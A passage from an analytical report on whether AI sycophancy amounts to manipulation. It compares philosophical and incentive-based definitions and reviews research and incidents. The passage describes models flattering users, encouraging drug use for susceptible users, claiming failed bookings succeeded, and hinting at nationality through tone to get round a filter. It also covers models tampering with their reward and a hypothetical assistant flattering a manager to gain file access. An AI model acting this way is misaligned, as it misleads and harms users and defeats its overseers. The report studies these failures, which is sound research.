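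He also suggests a test, which is to compare the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Flattery fails the test because an assistant that wanted to show the writer something about her draft would have said something else. The plain assessment and the correct date pass. The politician's arguments would also pass, so the test is more lenient than the definition. This makes the test more useful for chatbots, since under the definition nearly everything written by a system trained for approval counts as manipulation. But the test doesn't capture the risk that such a system would stop being honest if its audience stopped rewarding honesty.

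Klenk describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they achieve their goals, but indifference can come in degrees. Take again the writing assistant whose utility is the user's rating minus a penalty for inaccuracy, and multiply the penalty by a weight *w*. Praise for the weak draft then scores 0.9 − 0.1*w*, and an honest assessment scores 0.6. The assistant prefers praise as long as *w* is below 3. At *w* = 0 accuracy has no influence on it at all, and at *w* = 2 accuracy has some influence but the assistant flatters the writer anyway. It would be strange if the smallest concern for accuracy were enough to clear it of manipulation. (Accuracy is only a stand-in here, since a reply can be accurate and still reveal no reasons.)

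### Indifference to truth

Klenk's view resembles Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It measures how far fine-tuning with RLHF shifts the output of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b towards indifference to truth, and reports that this indifference arises systematically from optimising for human preferences. Both models are small and dated, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

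One could detect indifference by comparing an assistant's verdicts with its internal assessments. Suppose its internal states distinguish 50 good drafts from 50 bad ones. If it calls all 100 excellent, its verdicts carry no information about which drafts it represents as good. If it called only the bad ones excellent, a reader who knew this could recover its assessment by reversing each verdict. A liar's statements depend on his beliefs in this way, but a bullshitter's don't. The test requires reading the assistant's internal assessment correctly, because an assistant that represented every draft as good would also call them all excellent, and it would be a poor judge rather than an indifferent one.

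Indifference to truth isn't quite the same as indifference to reasons. A surgeon who presents a risk as a survival rate to win consent may make sure the figure is accurate without caring whether it helps the patient think. Conversely, a chatbot that invents a legal precedent for a lawyer may be indifferent to truth, but if the invention doesn't function to influence the lawyer, it isn't manipulation in Klenk's sense. His account can therefore exclude hallucination, unlike purely outcome-based definitions.

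Caving may not involve indifference to truth. If a model gives in because it puts far too much weight on the user's word, as Shapira and colleagues' updating experiments suggest, its answer still follows its estimate of what is true, even though that estimate is bad.

### Do users notice?

Whether sycophancy counts as hidden influence depends partly on what users can detect. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed autonomous vehicles with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept its position or moved towards the participant's, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants became more sceptical and found the conversation less genuine when the chatbot both changed its position and complimented them. They were much less likely to notice the change when its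 tone was neutral, and often found the chatbot more authentic.

If manipulation has to be hidden, lavish flattery may be less manipulative than a quiet change of opinion, even though flattery is what most people associate with manipulators. People who doubt a compliment may still be influenced by it, so noticing flattery doesn't prove that they resisted it. Sun and Wang's study covers a single topic, and they say future work should try more divisive topics and longer conversations.

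A participant could have noticed the chatbot's change of position by comparing its first message with its last. But no single conversation shows that the chatbot would have moved the other way for someone with the opposite view. Similarly, a writer can see that an assistant has praised her draft, but she would have to see what it tells other people to learn that the praise is worthless. Users can therefore be unaware of sycophancy even when no one is concealing it. Such sycophancy can meet a definition of manipulation based only on the target's awareness, but not one that requires the manipulator to conceal something.

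Li and colleagues call it "premise endorsement" when an AI system builds on a user's flawed premise without comment. This is probably even harder to notice. If a user asks how to price a product that nobody wants, a helpful list of pricing strategies doesn't look like flattery.

### Which of the four cases count

The literal bypassing definition excludes all four cases, because in each the user can still reason from what the assistant said. The other main versions divide the cases as follows, if faulty mental states are judged by an objective standard.

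| | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | Usually | If the user becomes surer of the wrong date | Depends on why training left the habit in place |
| Uniform praise | Until the user learns that everyone gets it | If the user believes it | Yes, if training kept it for the ratings |
| Tailored praise | Usually | If the user believes it | Yes |
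| Planned flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Planned flattery* is the only case that counts as manipulation under all three definitions. The manager can see the praise but not its purpose, she trusts the assistant for bad reasons, and the assistant chose its words for their effect on her.

*Tailored praise* is harder to notice than uniform praise. The users it flatters may hear from others that the assistant is a frank critic, which gives them less reason to discount what the assistant tells them.

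*Uniform praise* is not manipulation under an intention-based definition applied at run time, but it is under Klenk's account if training kept the habit because of the ratings. It then differs from planned flattery at most in degree, since both assistants may be entirely indifferent to whether their praise is informative. Uniform praise might not be sycophancy, however, by the recent standard of Li and colleagues, which requires a cue from the user, such as an opinion or a hope, and a shift in the response towards that cue. An assistant that would call any draft excellent isn't responding to a cue.

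*Caving* is the hardest case for Klenk's account because it may be either an error about evidence or a way of pleasing raters. A model that caves gives the user's word too much weight. If training preserved or increased that weight because raters like agreement, then caving has the function of pleasing them. This is probably true of at least some caving, since RLHF made agreement with users' mistakes more common in Shapira and colleagues' tests. Caving that predates training for approval is better described as a mistake.

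## Definitions by what training rewards

Whether caving is an error or a way of pleasing raters depends on how the developers trained the model. Incentive-based definitions make training the test for manipulation in general. In the simplest version, a system manipulates someone if training rewarded it for changing that person's beliefs, feelings or choices, and it now behaves as the reward encouraged.

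One advantage of this approach is that investigators can examine incentives before anyone is harmed. False beliefs and lost savings appear only once a product has users, but developers can test before then whether a reward model favours sycophantic replies. Shapira and colleagues did this with publicly available reward models.

Another advantage of these definitions is that developers may be able to prevent manipulation without understanding the system's inner workings. If training never rewards changing users' beliefs, it has no tendency to produce a system that changes them for reward, whether or not such a system would have intentions or a model of its users. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. They consider incentives crucial even for people who define manipulation without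 them.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find out what a training set-up rewards. In these graphs, an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what training rewards, and all other nodes for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision node means that the system can observe that fact.

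One of their examples is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect what he clicks on. The diagram therefore has an arrow from posts to clicks and a longer path from posts to opinions to clicks.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incentive. There is a *response incentive* on a fact if every optimal policy (every rule for choosing that earns the most reward) would sometimes choose differently if the fact were different. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend and the school affects their grades, but gender has no effect on either. The best predictor uses the school, so its predictions vary with race even though it never observes anyone's race. There is therefore a response incentive on race but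 not on gender. To find such incentives in a diagram, one deletes the arrows from observations that provide no useful information and looks for a remaining path from the fact to the decision.

There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact if the system can affect its reward by changing that fact. Formally, let X be the fact, U the total reward and X_d the value that X would take if the system chose d. A control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy,

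E[U_{X_d} | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes]

The left side is the expected reward if X alone responded as though the system had chosen d. If this differs from the ordinary expected reward, X is a means of earning reward. Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision through X to the reward. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so training may favour posts that make the user emotional.

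A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the effects could still cancel out. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses these diagrams to analyse a media recommender and reports that, in simulation, a standard learning algorithm exploited such an incentive by learning to shift users' preferences.

### Sycophancy in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues do not discuss sycophancy, so the diagram below is this report's own application of their definitions.

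The diagram has four nodes: the user's initial belief, the model's reply, the user's later belief, and his rating of the reply. The initial belief has arrows to the reply, because he states that belief in his message, to the rating, because he judges the reply by what he already thinks, and to his later belief. The reply has arrows to the rating and the later belief. No arrow leads from the later belief to the rating.

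Suppose a user rates a reply 0.9 if it matches his prior belief and 0.6 if it contradicts it, and that half of all users think the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and half think it fell in 1991. A model that always answers 1989 gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that agrees with every user gets 0.9. Every optimal policy agrees with the user, so there is a response incentive on his prior belief. A user who believes 1991 may also become surer of the wrong date, but this doesn't increase the model's reward, so it is a side effect and there is no control incentive on his later belief.

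If the conversation continues and the user gives a second rating that depends on what he believes after the first reply, then a path leads from the first reply through his belief to the second rating. For example, the model could get a higher second rating by persuading him that he has a gift for history, because he would then enjoy its next compliment more.

Sycophancy and manipulation seem to differ in kind. Sycophancy would match a belief the user already holds, which requires only a response incentive, while manipulation would work by changing the user's beliefs. However strong a response incentive becomes, it does not create a path to reward through a changed belief.

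### The missing node

The first diagram has an arrow straight from the reply to the rating, which leaves out the impression the user forms when he reads the reply. If we add a node for his impression, the path runs from the reply through the impression to the rating. The impression is a mental state that the model changes, so caving now comes with a control incentive too. Adding the node removes the difference in kind, although the user and the model have not changed.

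With the extra node, the definition would also cover honest answers. A model that correctly says 1989 to someone who knows the date gets its rating by giving him the impression that the answer is right. Any system trained directly on people's ratings has a control incentive on their impressions, so a definition that counted this incentive would apply to everything such a system learns to say.

Carroll and colleagues note more generally that it may often be ambiguous which nodes and arrows belong in a diagram, and that nobody has a clean way to separate a person's preferences from her beliefs. A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), largely avoids separating them. It uses a single "cognitive state" for everything that affects how someone evaluates a system, including moods and biases, because existing methods of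 learning rewards already mix these together.

The definition could count only mental states that outlast the rating. That would exclude someone's impression of a single reply but still include a taste for praise, and caving would again count as a response. This restriction is reasonable because people have more cause to object to lasting changes in themselves. But the diagram doesn't require it, and a system that frightens someone for ten seconds to get a click would not count as manipulative.

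It is also unclear where people belong in a diagram of RLHF. When developers optimise a chatbot against a reward model, the reward model scores the reply and no human reads it. The path from the reply to the score doesn't pass through anyone's mind, so on a strict reading there is no control incentive on any person. Flattery can still score well, because the reward model was trained on ratings from people who had read flattering replies.

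Everitt and colleagues identify a similar gap in their suggested remedy for the recommender. Its designers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make, so that the recommender would earn no reward for changing his opinions. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on his opinions. A reward model trained on raters' choices, however, includes the replies' effect on the raters. Carroll and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that RLHF may therefore lead a model to win raters over by any means available, including flattery.

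An incentive-based definition has to cover the collection of ratings as well as the optimisation that follows. Even then, training usually rewards the system for influencing paid raters rather than its users.

### How many turns count

Changing a user in a way that raises later rewards matters only if training counts those rewards. Suppose a user rates each plain reply 0.7. An assistant could instead spend the first turn making her crave praise, perhaps by dwelling on how little other people appreciate her. She finds this odd and rates that reply 0.2, but she rates every later reply, full of compliments, 0.9.

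A second user also gives plain replies 0.7. He gives the first flattering reply 0.9, but then loses trust in the assistant and gives 0.6 from then on. The table shows the total reward for each strategy.

| Turns counted | Plain replies to either user | Make the first user crave praise | Flatter the second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
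| 4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Making the first user crave praise yields less total reward than not doing so over three turns (2.0 against 2.1), but more over four (2.9 against 2.8). Over H turns, it yields more when 0.2 + 0.9(H − 1) > 0.7H, which means H > 3.5. Flattering the second user yields more reward than not doing so over one or two turns and less over four, although an assistant that knew which turn was the last could still flatter him then. A developer who extended the horizon from two turns to four would therefore remove the incentive to flatter the second user and create an incentive to make the first crave praise.

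Both patterns appear in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. They prove that a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to change someone permanently if the system can do so and the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it. They also describe clickbait, which earns clicks immediately but erodes users' trust in the platform. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

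Chatbot training has mostly used short horizons. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being. According to the paper, RLHF and similar methods rely on preference labels from single sessions, which overemphasise immediate comfort and smooth conversation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes basing rewards on measures of how users change over time, such as whether they are losing skills.

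Rewards of this kind could make training account for the harm flattery does. They would also deliberately create a control incentive, because the system could increase its reward by changing the user's later state. How safe this is depends on how developers measure that state. For instance, if they rewarded a rise in users' self-reported confidence, the system could easily earn the reward through flattery.

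In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test shortening the horizon on language models. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that this gives the model no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

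In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With the short horizon, it did not. The experiment shows that removing an incentive can change what a language model learns, at least in a task with two steps. Nobody was influenced, though, since the hints only affected the model's own next decision.

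Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy, because a sycophantic reply earns its reward in a single step. The method also leaves the system an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Their result supports a practical distinction between sycophancy and schemes that take several turns, because a remedy for one need not work for the other. It doesn't establish that only the schemes are manipulation.

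### Incentives and behaviour can come apart

An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for the behaviour it rewards, and a system may fail to act on one for reasons other than short training. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so training rewarded the model for mentioning it. The model still didn't mention it and kept hinting through its tone. The researchers think the model was already disposed to avoid the subject before this training, and so rarely tried the rewarded behaviour.

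*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that merely telling models about an incentive in a prompt made little difference in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted, but that incentives built into the structure of bargaining and committee tasks did change behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that an incentive has no effect if it doesn't enter the agent's decision problem. Both papers concern incentives at run time, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But they suggest that an auditor should look at what determines the reward, not at how a prompt describes the reward.

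Manipulative behaviour can also arise without any reward for influence. A language model learns to write by predicting text, including novels that contain guilt trips. Training rewards the model for predicting those passages accurately, regardless of their effect on a reader. If the model later uses a guilt trip to keep a lonely user talking, an incentive-based definition would not count this as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' definition, which assesses benefit by the system's objective function, could exclude it for the same reason.

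Requiring that the system also behave as its training encouraged would exclude cases where the incentive had no effect. The guilt trip has no equally simple fix, because dropping the incentive requirement would turn the definition into one based on process or outcomes.

The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, a limitation Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A path through the user's beliefs that is worth a thousandth of a rating point looks the same as one worth half a point. Anyone who wants to compare two systems on one scale also has to estimate the rewards.

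### The good tutor

A definition based on control incentives also wrongly includes the maths tutor, as the broadest intention-based definition does. If developers reward the tutor for its students' test scores, a path leads from its choice of exercises, through what the students know, to its reward, so it has a control incentive on their beliefs. The same kind of path leads from the replies of the assistant that makes a user crave praise, through that craving, to the assistant's reward.

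The objection applies to more than teaching. Carroll and colleagues describe a simple model in which a system can turn a person into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad of the change. They point out that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable. If so, no definition that uses only the structure of the rewards can separate good influence from bad.

They suggest requiring that every version of the person, before and after the change, prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing. The tutor would probably pass, because students usually want to learn algebra and are usually glad once they have. The system that converts Bob fails, because he didn't want to be converted.

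In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant for help with eating healthily, but the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. She ends up content with her diet, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she asked for help. This is close to everyday sycophancy, and it shows that an assistant giving a series of comforting replies can have a control incentive if training rewards later satisfaction.

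The requirement is so strict that doing nothing may be the only behaviour that meets it when a person's earlier and later selves disagree enough. It also relies on the person's approval, so the definition no longer depends only on the reward structure.

### Delicate states

Designers can choose some facts about a person that a system should never gain reward by changing, instead of judging influence case by case. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily cause harm through it. Their examples include political beliefs. This partially answers the tutor objection. Knowledge of algebra isn't delicate, because a test can specify what students ought to believe, whereas nobody should specify a reward for the right political opinions.

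Farquhar and colleagues reward an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate each reward as if the person had stayed where he was. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If he falls in by accident, the agent does take the short path, so it still responds to his position but has no incentive to change it.

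The same calculation works for the user who could be made to crave praise. Over four turns, creating the craving earned 2.9 and plain replies earned 2.8. If the later replies are instead rated as a user who never acquired the craving would rate them, each earns at most 0.7, and the total falls to at most 0.2 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.3. Creating the craving then earns less than plain replies over any number of turns.

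This also suggests a reason for leaving impressions out. If designers treated the user's impression of each reply as delicate, they would have to calculate every rating as if the reply had made no impression. All replies would then get the same rating, and training could not favor one over another. Designers can protect a user's lasting tastes and beliefs in this way, but not the impression on which a rating is based.

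But removing the incentive doesn't prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues add that the delicate state must be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

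Users' beliefs may not be stable in conversations with chatbots either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses real conversations in which an AI assistant might have distorted someone's view of reality. Sycophantic validation was the most common way this could happen. Users often asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion escalated in most of the groups of conversations examined. A model could contribute to this escalation with only a response incentive in each turn. It would agree with the user's latest belief, he would go a little further, and it would agree again. His beliefs might end up far from where they began, although none of the model's reward came from changing them.

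*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a path-specific method to sycophancy in language models. A user who disagrees with a model is applying social pressure but may also be providing evidence. The method adjusts the model's hidden states as it answers, using a counterfactual run of the same model as the reference. It was the only method tested that let the model resist pressure while still responding to evidence. Training a model to resist made it resist more widely, but also made it less responsive to evidence. The path-specific method limits what the model responds to without altering what training rewarded it for changing, so it suits caving if caving is mainly a response to pressure.

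### The four cases by their incentives

If the diagram leaves out users' impressions, *caving* needs only a response incentive, so it differs in kind from manipulation. Including impressions makes the difference one of degree, but the same is then true of answering correctly. It is better to count only users' lasting states. Caving is then manipulation if training counted later ratings and rewarded the model for making users more confident in their mistakes.

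*Uniform praise* doesn't involve a response incentive on anything about the user, because the assistant gives everyone the same reply. It may involve a control incentive, depending on why the praise earned high ratings. The reward depended on a lasting belief if raters gave high ratings because they came to believe their drafts were excellent, but on a momentary impression if they only enjoyed the tone.

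*Tailored praise* counts as less manipulative here than under definitions that require a model of the target, because the assistant responds to users' existing taste for flattery. As with uniform praise, training creates a control incentive if the ratings depend on users believing the compliments. It creates another if it covers enough turns to reward the assistant for strengthening users' taste for praise.

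*Planned flattery* can have the clearest control incentive. If training included long tasks in which access to files led to reward, the assistant could earn reward by flattering the manager, winning their trust and so gaining access. But the assistant might have learned the same scheme from stories about con men, without ever being rewarded for gaining someone's trust. It would flatter the manager in the same way and for the same hidden purpose, but an incentive-based definition would not count this as manipulation. This is a good reason not to make a training incentive a necessary condition, though it is useful to look for one before release.

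## Whether training for approval leads from sycophancy to targeted manipulation

An assistant that flatters a manager to get access to her files might have learned to do this from stories about con men. It might also have developed the behavior from sycophancy, since training for approval could first teach it to flatter everyone, and further training could then teach it whom to flatter and when.

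People who take this second route seriously still disagree about what it would show. Some think targeted manipulation is what sycophancy turns into under enough optimisation, so that the two belong on one scale. Others think flattery becomes manipulation only when training adds something new, such as planning or a model of the target, and that no amount of extra flattery can supply it. Arguments about this often run three claims together:

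- *Common cause*: training for approval produces both sycophancy and manipulation.
- *Gradual transition*: as training continues, a model's behaviour passes from one to the other in small steps.
- *Sameness in kind*: sycophancy already has some of whatever makes manipulation manipulative.

Experiments can test for a common cause and a gradual transition. Sameness in kind also depends on how one defines manipulation.

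### How strongly approval favours agreement

Training for approval can only amplify what the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for three replies to a user who states one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive defence of the mistake. The reward model scored the defence above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

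Crowdworkers also chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they probably picked the defence because it convinced them, not because it flattered them. Some of their apparent preference for sycophancy may therefore be a failure to spot errors.

More optimisation didn't always produce more sycophancy. When the researchers sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and its feedback on their work became more biased. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

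In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured the preference for agreement in three datasets of human ratings and found it weak. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had also used, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is right.

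The raters differed most over invalid moral claims. Agreeable replies had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points among the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. How much training for approval favours sycophancy therefore depends considerably on who the raters are.

### Learning whom to encourage

The best evidence of a path from sycophancy to something more selective comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, played by language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations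 and repeated the process. They used four settings:

- In *therapy talk*, a user wants to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and likes replies that support it.
- In *political questions*, the user's question reveals a political opinion.
- In *booking assistance*, a booking tool fails, and the user can't see that it has failed.
- In *action advice*, a user is undecided about doing something harmful. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

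Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then reran the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by their descriptions, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when no user was described as gullible.

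An invented example shows why this earns higher ratings. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 0.9 and sound advice 0.4, while other users rate encouragement 0.1 and sound advice 0.8. The table gives the average rating for each strategy.

| Strategy | All users susceptible | 2% susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.400 | 0.792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.900 | 0.116 |
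| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.900 | 0.802 |

If everyone is susceptible, the model gains nothing by telling users apart. If only a few are, indiscriminate encouragement does very badly and selective encouragement does best. The training objective is the same in both columns, so selective behaviour can emerge without the developer adding anything. But the model must be able to identify the susceptible users, which it wouldn't need to do if it encouraged everyone.

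Williams and colleagues describe the result in the therapy setting as "extreme sycophancy" when every user rewards encouragement, but their overview lists the setting under "targeted manipulation". A susceptible user could read the same words whichever label applies.

Definitions that require the system to have a model of its target would count the selective version if representing what a user wants is enough to meet that requirement. The behaviour is close to tailored praise, except that the model encourages harmful plans instead of giving compliments. Klenk's account also covers it, because training reinforced the encouragement because of the ratings it earned, whether or not it gave users any reason to act. Outcome-based definitions would count it if real users came to harm.

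Incentive-based definitions divide the settings differently. In therapy talk, the model responds to a wish that the user already has, and one reply earns the whole reward. That requires a response incentive but, if one leaves out momentary impressions, no control incentive. In action advice, the reward depends on what the user decides to do, so the model gains by changing the decision. On this kind of definition, action advice is the clearer case of manipulation, although nobody in it was singled out. (Williams and colleagues admit that its reward scheme is unrealistic.)

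### Did the model intend to manipulate anyone?

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the harmful behaviour by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This new tactic appeared only after retraining, so the result shows that retraining produced a substitute for lying. It doesn't show whether the finished model would look for another tactic within a conversation when its first was blocked, as one would expect of an agent with an intention.

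The researchers also gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users a private scratchpad to reason on before replying. It often wrote that it would manipulate or deceive a user for the user's own good, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This would satisfy a rule like *CogManip*'s, which tests for an instrumental purpose in the model's reasoning. But in its written reasoning the model nearly always justified whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its reply. They also compare the selective behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. If that comparison is right, the model fails the run-time test of intention.

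These models often did no worse on sycophancy tests than before training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. If manipulation were simply extreme sycophancy, the models should have done badly on these tests. The results are only weak evidence against treating the two as a single quantity, however, because the tests contained few conversations of the kind that had triggered the behaviour in training.

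These experiments have large limitations. All the users were simulated, and some of the feedback rules were designed to reward harm. The models were small, although the researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten turns produced no more harm than training over one or two, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. The results show that this kind of optimisation can produce selective influence, but not how often it does so in products.

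### Misleading evaluators without flattering them

Training for approval can also teach a model to mislead people whose opinions it doesn't know. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

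The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' work was hardly more often correct. The next table shows how often evaluators accepted incorrect work.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
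| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones still passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When models trained on actual correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

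This is manipulation under a definition that includes any output that reliably misleads people. It is also manipulation on Klenk's account, since training kept these methods because they earned approval. Most definitions of sycophancy would exclude it, because the evaluators hadn't stated a view for the model to agree with and the model didn't praise them. Training for approval can therefore lead to misleading behaviour without first producing sycophancy.

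The experiment doesn't show that the models intended to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour "unintended", but they mean that the developers didn't intend it. They also tried a detector that almost perfectly identifies flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The two models may have been doing different things internally, but a detector tuned to one model can fail on another for many reasons.

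### From sycophancy to tampering with the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether sycophancy could lead to behaviour that looks much worse. They trained models on a series of tasks with flawed rewards, including rewards for sycophancy, and some models went on to tamper with the reward itself. Ye and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions can go on to seek reward more strategically, and that standard safety training doesn't reliably prevent this. Williams and colleagues instead emphasise that the tampering was very rare, even though the curriculum was designed to encourage it.

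This experiment is better evidence that one way of gaming a reward can generalise to another than that sycophancy grows into manipulation, although people often cite it for the second claim. A model can edit its own reward without influencing anyone. If it alters a number in a file that nobody reads, it has cheated, but it has not changed anyone's beliefs or choices. It would be manipulating people if it also hid the edit from them so that they would leave it in place.

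### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval training has gone wrong outside the laboratory. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

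The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In tests before the release, a small number of users had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the users' reactions. The release process included no test for sycophancy.

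OpenAI's account of the update is good evidence that user feedback can increase sycophancy in a product that then had 500 million weekly users. It isn't proof, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company said that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it did not report that the model had learned to target particular users. A definition based on harm could count the update as manipulation if users acted on bad advice, though nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the model planned to influence them.

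### Follow-up studies of 2026

Besides analysing ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed sycophancy grow as they trained Llama 3.2 3B with another language model as the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. The judge's instructions emphasised one of these values in some runs and its opposite in others. One set of instructions, which a language model had written without being asked about sycophancy, rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

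After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the two rates were 39.88% and 36.93%. So sycophancy can grow smoothly with training, but here it went only from some sycophancy to slightly more. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

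The same researchers tested how information about the user affects 14 existing models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put a one-paragraph user profile before a message written to invite unwarranted agreement. A profile that fitted the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

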